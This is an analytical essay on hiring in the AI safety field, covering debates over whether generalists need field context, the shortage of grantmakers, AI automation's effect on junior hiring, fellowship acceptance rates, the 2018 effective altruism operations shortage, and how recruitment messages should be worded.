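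80,000 Hours argues that context on AI safety matters because organisations in the field make decisions that ordinary business experience would not suggest. For example, a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years may budget very differently from a normal charity. Staff who share the mission are also likely to enjoy the work more, and small teams have little time to train people who lack that context.

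Several participants in the 2026 interview study thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, while professional judgement takes years or decades to develop. They described someone with no AI safety experience who joined an organisation to work with outside institutions, learned the context within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Someone who does soft ops at a think tank covering dozens of subjects similarly replied to the residency's organisers that a really good manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks, and that employers who assume otherwise may have missed good people.

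One of the organisers answered that it can take months and often doesn't work. In a small organisation, a programme manager makes strategic decisions almost every week, and newcomers tend to get them wrong because they start with bad ideas about the field's priorities. He agreed that large organisations can use people with less context, because jobs there are more specialised. Someone who had run a small AI safety group added that an employer may be content for an accountant without context to remain an accountant, but a manager without it may have little prospect of promotion.

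People disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Someone choosing which researchers to fund needs to know a lot about AI, unlike someone building a payroll system. Barnes's respondents thought many jobs required relatively little knowledge of AI. Several said that, outside technical research, an introductory course or a fellowship could give enough context to someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience.

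The successful outsider is a single case, and employers rarely learn how the outsiders they rejected would have done. They could find out more by giving short contracts to some applicants they would otherwise reject. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that the field makes too little use of contract and consulting work, which would let employers see people's work before hiring them.

### The shortage of grantmakers

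Grantmaking is the only job here for which employers have tried to estimate how much another person adds. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do it. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, gave more than $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The review discloses that Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder.

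Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he argued, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient's job page gives a lower figure of more than $10 million a year for the average grantmaker on its global risks team.

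The blogger Scott Alexander questioned this in a comment. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that another funder brings in people temporarily to make such grants after a month or two of investigation. He asked why Coefficient's money should have to wait if that works. He also complained that organisations appeal for help and then reject thousands of capable applicants because they want someone with six years' experience.

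Muehlhauser replied that well-run organisations may still have funding gaps because they want a wider range of donors, because their next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or because Coefficient's staff haven't had time to examine it. Much of the new work would involve finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes more time than answering applications. He said that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people who have just finished undergraduate or graduate study, and named four such hires who had each directed a lot of money in their first eighteen months. A reader pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford.

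The exchange makes the $30 million figure a weaker measure of impact. If the money would otherwise go out a year later, the grantmaker adds only the benefit of starting earlier and of any better choices she makes. That benefit could still be very large, especially if powerful AI arrives soon, but it is less than the good done by the whole $30 million.

Funders also say they lack founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2025) said that Coefficient and other funders had received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. *Talent Constraints*, however, found only anecdotes about a shortage of founders and no incubator that had reported one.

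### What automation is changing

AI may be making inexperienced engineers less useful to employers. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept bad code that somebody then has to rewrite. The organisations expected to want fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. MATS has not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report predicted later hiring.

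The newest detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which accounted for 253 of the 645 AI company postings on the 80,000 Hours board. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes figures from the full report showing that the junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and that of technical staff from 21% to 14%.

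These figures are proportions, and the company tripled in size. If it tripled over the same period, Anthropic now has nearly twice as many junior technical staff as it did at the start. The number of juniors it hires has fallen only if its total technical hiring has grown less than threefold. A famous, fast-growing company can also attract more experienced people than it used to, even if AI has no effect on its needs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, says outside researchers questioned the report's motives and framing because Anthropic sells the agents and was preparing to list on the stock market.

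Evidence from the wider economy is mixed. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that American software job listings rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related jobs, while young developers' employment fell 20%. The Associated Press's *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) also describes a difficult market for new graduates. But TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) covers research that has so far found no such effect on recent graduates.

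When hiring researchers, employers currently favour what MATS calls Iterators, people who quickly run experiments within an established research programme. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors, who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. Iterating is the research that diligent people without exceptional ability are most likely to do well, so this change would make it harder for them to become researchers.

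The residency's organisers think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work, which would favour generalists. *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді* (Сизов, 2026) offers some support for this view, reporting that technical teams fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's staff. The company attributed this partly to the normal growth of its business departments and partly to coding tools that let staff outside those teams build software. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over technical expertise.

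But AI is changing generalists' work too. Anthropic's staff now process more contracts and close more sales per person, so the same amount of support work may need fewer people. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce, and some now build tools to keep track of it. Operations assistants who mainly fill in forms are competing with software, but those who can decide what deserves a colleague's attention may become more useful.

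## What happens to people who take the advice, and which message helps the field

### What applicants report

One student finished a selective fellowship for people not yet at university and expected the next step to be fairly easy. He then spent six months applying to other fellowships without getting into any. In August 2025 he looked into why and concluded that the field trains people mainly to be researchers, although most of the leaders he spoke to thought other skills were more urgently needed. He argued that someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be outstanding at government work or advocacy but never find out, because research looks like the only way in.

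A commenter thought he had probably started too far along the usual route, which goes from an introductory course to unpaid part-time programmes and only then to paid fellowships. Nobody had made this clear to him. Another commenter replied that SPAR, one of the part-time programmes, had also become hard to get into.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes a similar search later in her career. She is a freelance web designer who took up AI safety in late 2025. She redesigned one organisation's events page and another's whole website for free, took courses, and treated her paying clients as a side project. Advisers kept telling her that the field needed her skills, but after six months she had some promising leads and no paid contract.

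Long experience doesn't guarantee a job in the field either. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with seven people on the hiring side and 18 professionals trying to enter the field, who had worked for 15 years on average. One of the professionals went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and seven of the 18 no longer felt able to keep trying. In a separate discussion, someone who had spent more than twelve years building organisations from scratch complained that employers kept rejecting their CV for lack of an AI safety background, even for jobs that mostly involved setting up systems.

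Employers had complaints too. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects job. Some applicants could not talk about the experience on their CVs. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations records did badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. That is a reason to distrust CVs, and it suggests that employers who screen by CV reject some of the people they want.

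A hiring manager who replied to the student defended the preference for insiders. He said he would choose a former MATS fellow who had become a research manager over an MBA who had switched from a technology company, because he could train the fellow to manage adequately but could not give the MBA enough technical understanding to set priorities. The student said this had changed his mind. The argument is much weaker for jobs that don't involve managing technical work.

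Some outsiders do get jobs in AI safety. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by a former school principal who now works full-time in the field. Joping Chai worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service before becoming people and operations manager at Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. But *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement for a panel she was due to speak on, describes the route into the field as largely informal and dependent on referrals.

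These accounts are good evidence of what people go through when they apply, but poor evidence of how many fail. The interviewers found most of the professionals in their study through their own earlier article about how hard it is to get in, and they did not separate those who had since found jobs from those still looking. People hired at the first attempt have little reason to write about it, and people who read about the competition and never apply don't appear in these accounts at all. Insiders tend to overlook the failures instead because, as a commenter told Marais, everyone they work with is an applicant who succeeded.

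### How many get in

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate at many research fellowships below 3%, based on its author's then-unpublished research. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, give a rate of about 3% for their own nine-week fellowship in London and 1% to 5% for similar programmes. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). In summer 2022, its first round open to all applicants, it had accepted a third.

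Fellowships for other kinds of work are no easier to get into. The student counted three of them in 2025, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. Kairos and the research centre Constellation ran the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists, in summer 2026 and planned for 15 to 30 residents. A commenter on the organisers' announcement corrected a rumour of 6,000 applications to 1,500, which implies that 1% to 2% got in. The organisers hoped that most residents who wanted jobs would be in full-time posts within twelve months of finishing, so a fair count of placements has to wait until August 2027.

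A 3% acceptance rate understates an applicant's chance of getting at least one offer, because the same people apply to many programmes. Ten independent applications at 3% each would give a 26% chance of at least one offer. Real applications aren't independent, since programmes look for similar things and a weak applicant will be weak everywhere. But *Talent Constraints* points out that apparently similar fellowships use different criteria, and that reviewers facing thousands of applications can spend little time on each, so a good applicant may fail by chance. It also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Rightly or wrongly, their reviewers didn't find enough applicants they wanted.

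Repeated applications take a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is a first-hand account by an applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS alone and received no offer: four hours on the general form, thirteen on sections for particular mentors and five on tests. Pivotal has since cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes per mentor. Prospects look much better for those who get in. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, though other programmes may well do worse.

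### The operations shortage of 2018

Effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety's workforce came, had a similar argument in 2018. That March, 80,000 Hours published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (Todd and Duda, 2018), an article on a shortage of operations staff. It argued that operations was among the most valuable work in the movement and in efforts to prevent human extinction.

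The evidence was weaker than the title suggested. The 80,000 Hours article, still online in revised form as *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, relies largely on a 2017 survey of leaders in effective altruism. The leaders ranked operations below both generalist research and management among their own organisations' needs. The median leader valued a recent junior hire at $250,000 in donations over three years and a senior one at $1 million, but these figures covered every kind of job. For operations hires specifically, 80,000 Hours asked a couple of managers, one of whom valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million.

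80,000 Hours began to qualify the message within months. In June 2018 it advertised a podcast episode, *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*, as partly about what the article had got wrong. That November, in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, it accepted part of the blame for confusion about the term and explained that fields lack specific skills, rarely talent in general. It also said that it and others had sometimes called an organisation "talent constrained" if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning money to donate. An organisation with one vacancy and five hundred good applicants can meet that definition, so the label doesn't indicate a job-seeker's chance of being hired.

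*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous post from 2019, lists 20 applications in twelve months and no offers. The jobs were in work on the long-term future, movement-building and grantmaking, so the post is not specifically about AI safety. The applicant had understood that the EA movement was desperate for people, and came away feeling that it wanted other people instead. The applicant wrote that knowing about the competition would have led them to apply more carefully and look at other careers earlier, or at least to feel less like a failure.

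*Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, written in response, pointed to the November article, which had already explained that a talent gap does not mean a lack of available people. 80,000 Hours had promoted the idea of talent gaps in Todd (2015), *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. In April 2019, it added a warning to that article that the page might mislead readers unless they also read the clarifications.

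After editing its operations article in 2020, 80,000 Hours added a note that the need for operations staff had become somewhat smaller. More people had become interested, partly because of the article, several hiring rounds had succeeded, and the remaining openings were more competitive. Hiring from outside the movement had also come to seem easier. Someone working in policy later quoted this note and disagreed, having heard from senior people at three or more organisations that the shortage was worse than ever. 80,000 Hours then came to a similar view, writing that the growth in funding in 2021 and 2022 meant that organisations needed more operations staff.

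In May 2026 the page still recommended operations, based on the 2017 survey and that note on funding. It also still warned that hiring operations staff from outside the movement "usually doesn't work out", which is hard to reconcile with the note from 2020.

The first shortage therefore seems to have eased within about two years, at least in 80,000 Hours' view, partly because people responded to the appeal. The appeal succeeded, but it didn't help anyone who spent those two years retraining and arrived after the openings had gone. People who act on today's reports of a generalist shortage run the same risk, especially since a good part of the present demand depends on how much funders give.

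### A broad message or a selective one

The best argument for telling people that AI safety needs all kinds of skills is that capable people rule themselves out. Avital did this when she chose medieval history. Staff at 80,000 Hours often meet people who seem promising to them for operations but think they would be bad at it. Malo Bourgon, who joined MIRI to do operations and became its chief operating officer, says that people with this talent rarely realise how few others have it. Talk of genius presumably makes this worse, since modest people will assume it excludes them.

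Telling people about the competition can put them off too. Under Nick's (2026) post *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a reader with small children, a demanding job and no degree from a famous college wrote that there was no point in applying if organisations could fill every job with graduates of elite universities. The reader was mainly asking whether they could, rather than complaining.

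Nick asked why people with excellent credentials still struggled to find work on problems that 80,000 Hours calls neglected. Barnes, who manages the organisation's job board, replied that many of them lack the context or particular skills for the job, and that organisations that need more people may not have enough managers to absorb them. He added that there were many valuable jobs outside the organisations everyone was applying to.

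Nick did not find this reassuring. He replied that an employer with three hundred good applicants can insist on a perfect match, and that this is what a surplus of candidates looks like. During the pandemic, technology companies that urgently wanted staff hired imperfect candidates and trained them. He also asked why, if managers are the real constraint, more of the money doesn't go into training them. The pandemic is an awkward comparison, since many of those companies laid people off soon afterwards, but the question about managers is a good one. Barnes's answer also means that a problem can need more people even if no organisation working on it does.

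Another commenter compared the message to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after fifty customers. Even if the dish is as good as promised, the people who crossed town and missed it will not come back. The commenter thought the restaurant could keep advertising but should say how many portions it had. Somebody objected that a queue can make a restaurant more attractive. That may be true, but job-seekers in this field lose far more by waiting than diners do. One had been unemployed for fifteen months and had spent over six of them looking for operations work of this kind. Karen Alston, a communications executive trying to make the same move as Marais, suspects that the system selects people who can withstand a long period of uncertainty over those who would contribute most.

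Those who favour a more selective message also worry about the damage weak recruits can do. AISafety.info's warning about clumsy outreach may apply even more to operations. One forum commenter observed that bad research usually does little harm beyond wasting a mentor's time, while bad operations work can seriously hurt an organisation. The student confirmed that employers had told him they were reluctant to take on beginners for this reason. Beginners pose less risk if they start with a task that a colleague can check.

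A commenter on Nick's post claimed that if a tenth as many people applied for each job, the best of them would be hardly any worse. Whether that is right depends on how much output varies from person to person. Suppose that 500 people apply instead of 50, that the extra applicants are as good on average as the rest, and that the employer's tests predict a quarter of the variation in performance. In ordinary jobs, where the standard deviation of output is about a third of the average, the person hired from the larger pool would produce more, by about 13% of an average worker's output. If each application takes four hours, the extra 450 people spend 1,800 hours, roughly a working year. The better hire would need about eight years to make up for that time with extra output.

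If output instead follows the lognormal curve with a sigma of 1, the larger pool adds about 1.3 times an average worker's output a year, which makes up for the extra time spent applying in nine months. A wide appeal therefore makes more sense for work in which a few people achieve most, which is nearly the opposite of the two camps' usual positions. This calculation leaves out the reviewers' time, and the gain shrinks if a broader message mainly attracts weaker applicants. It also matters that the employer gets the better hire while the rejected applicants bear most of the burden.

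Many people on both sides would accept a message that was both welcoming and accurate, but it is hard to write. One of Marais's readers suggested that the field should at least say it lacks "highly skilled generalists". Ben West, who was trying to hire some, replied that he had considered this and other wordings and found a problem with each. He said that people take "senior" to mean years of service, so talented young people don't apply, while "highly skilled" sounds pretentious and mostly tests candidates' confidence. Inviting anyone who has already done the job leaves out those who could learn it, and asking trusted friends for names means never hiring outside his own circle. A commenter on Nick's post likewise doubted that any honest warning could avoid deterring some of the people organisations need.

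A message may work better if it gives numbers instead of adjectives. Häberli and colleagues tell readers that Pivotal takes about 3% of applicants, but that people who want a research or policy career in AI safety should probably apply anyway. They also link to a calculator for working out whether applying is worth the time. Few job advertisements do anything similar, though an employer could easily state how many people applied last time and how many reached an interview.

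Programmes can also steer applicants towards work that suits them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, compares rejection letters from more than twenty organisations. It divides rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong kind of programme, and long shots. Nearly all the letters told everyone to apply again, which is poor advice for an engineer who has applied for a communications fellowship. Almost half recommended BlueDot, whose courses many recipients had presumably already taken. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, has seven versions of its letter. It invites overqualified applicants to teach and directs others to a more suitable track.

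Letters like these take little effort and would have saved the student some months, but they work only if reviewers can tell the groups apart. Reviewers can easily spot an application to the wrong track. It is harder to tell applicants who came close from those who had little chance, because MATS's application data predicted mentors' ratings poorly. There must also be somewhere to send people. Directing a failed researcher to a programme for generalists that accepts 1% or 2% of applicants does little to help her unless she can also find short paid contracts, a job in government or something useful to do in her spare time.

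Neither side in these exchanges cites a study that compares the effects of the two messages. Both rely on people they have met, whether promising candidates who nearly didn't apply or exhausted ones who wish they hadn't. A job board or a large fellowship could test the messages by showing visitors one of two descriptions at random, one stressing the range of skills the field needs and the other the standard it expects. Besides counting applications, it would need to compare how well each group did on the same work test, marked by people who didn't know which description the applicants had read, and what the rejected applicants were doing a year later.
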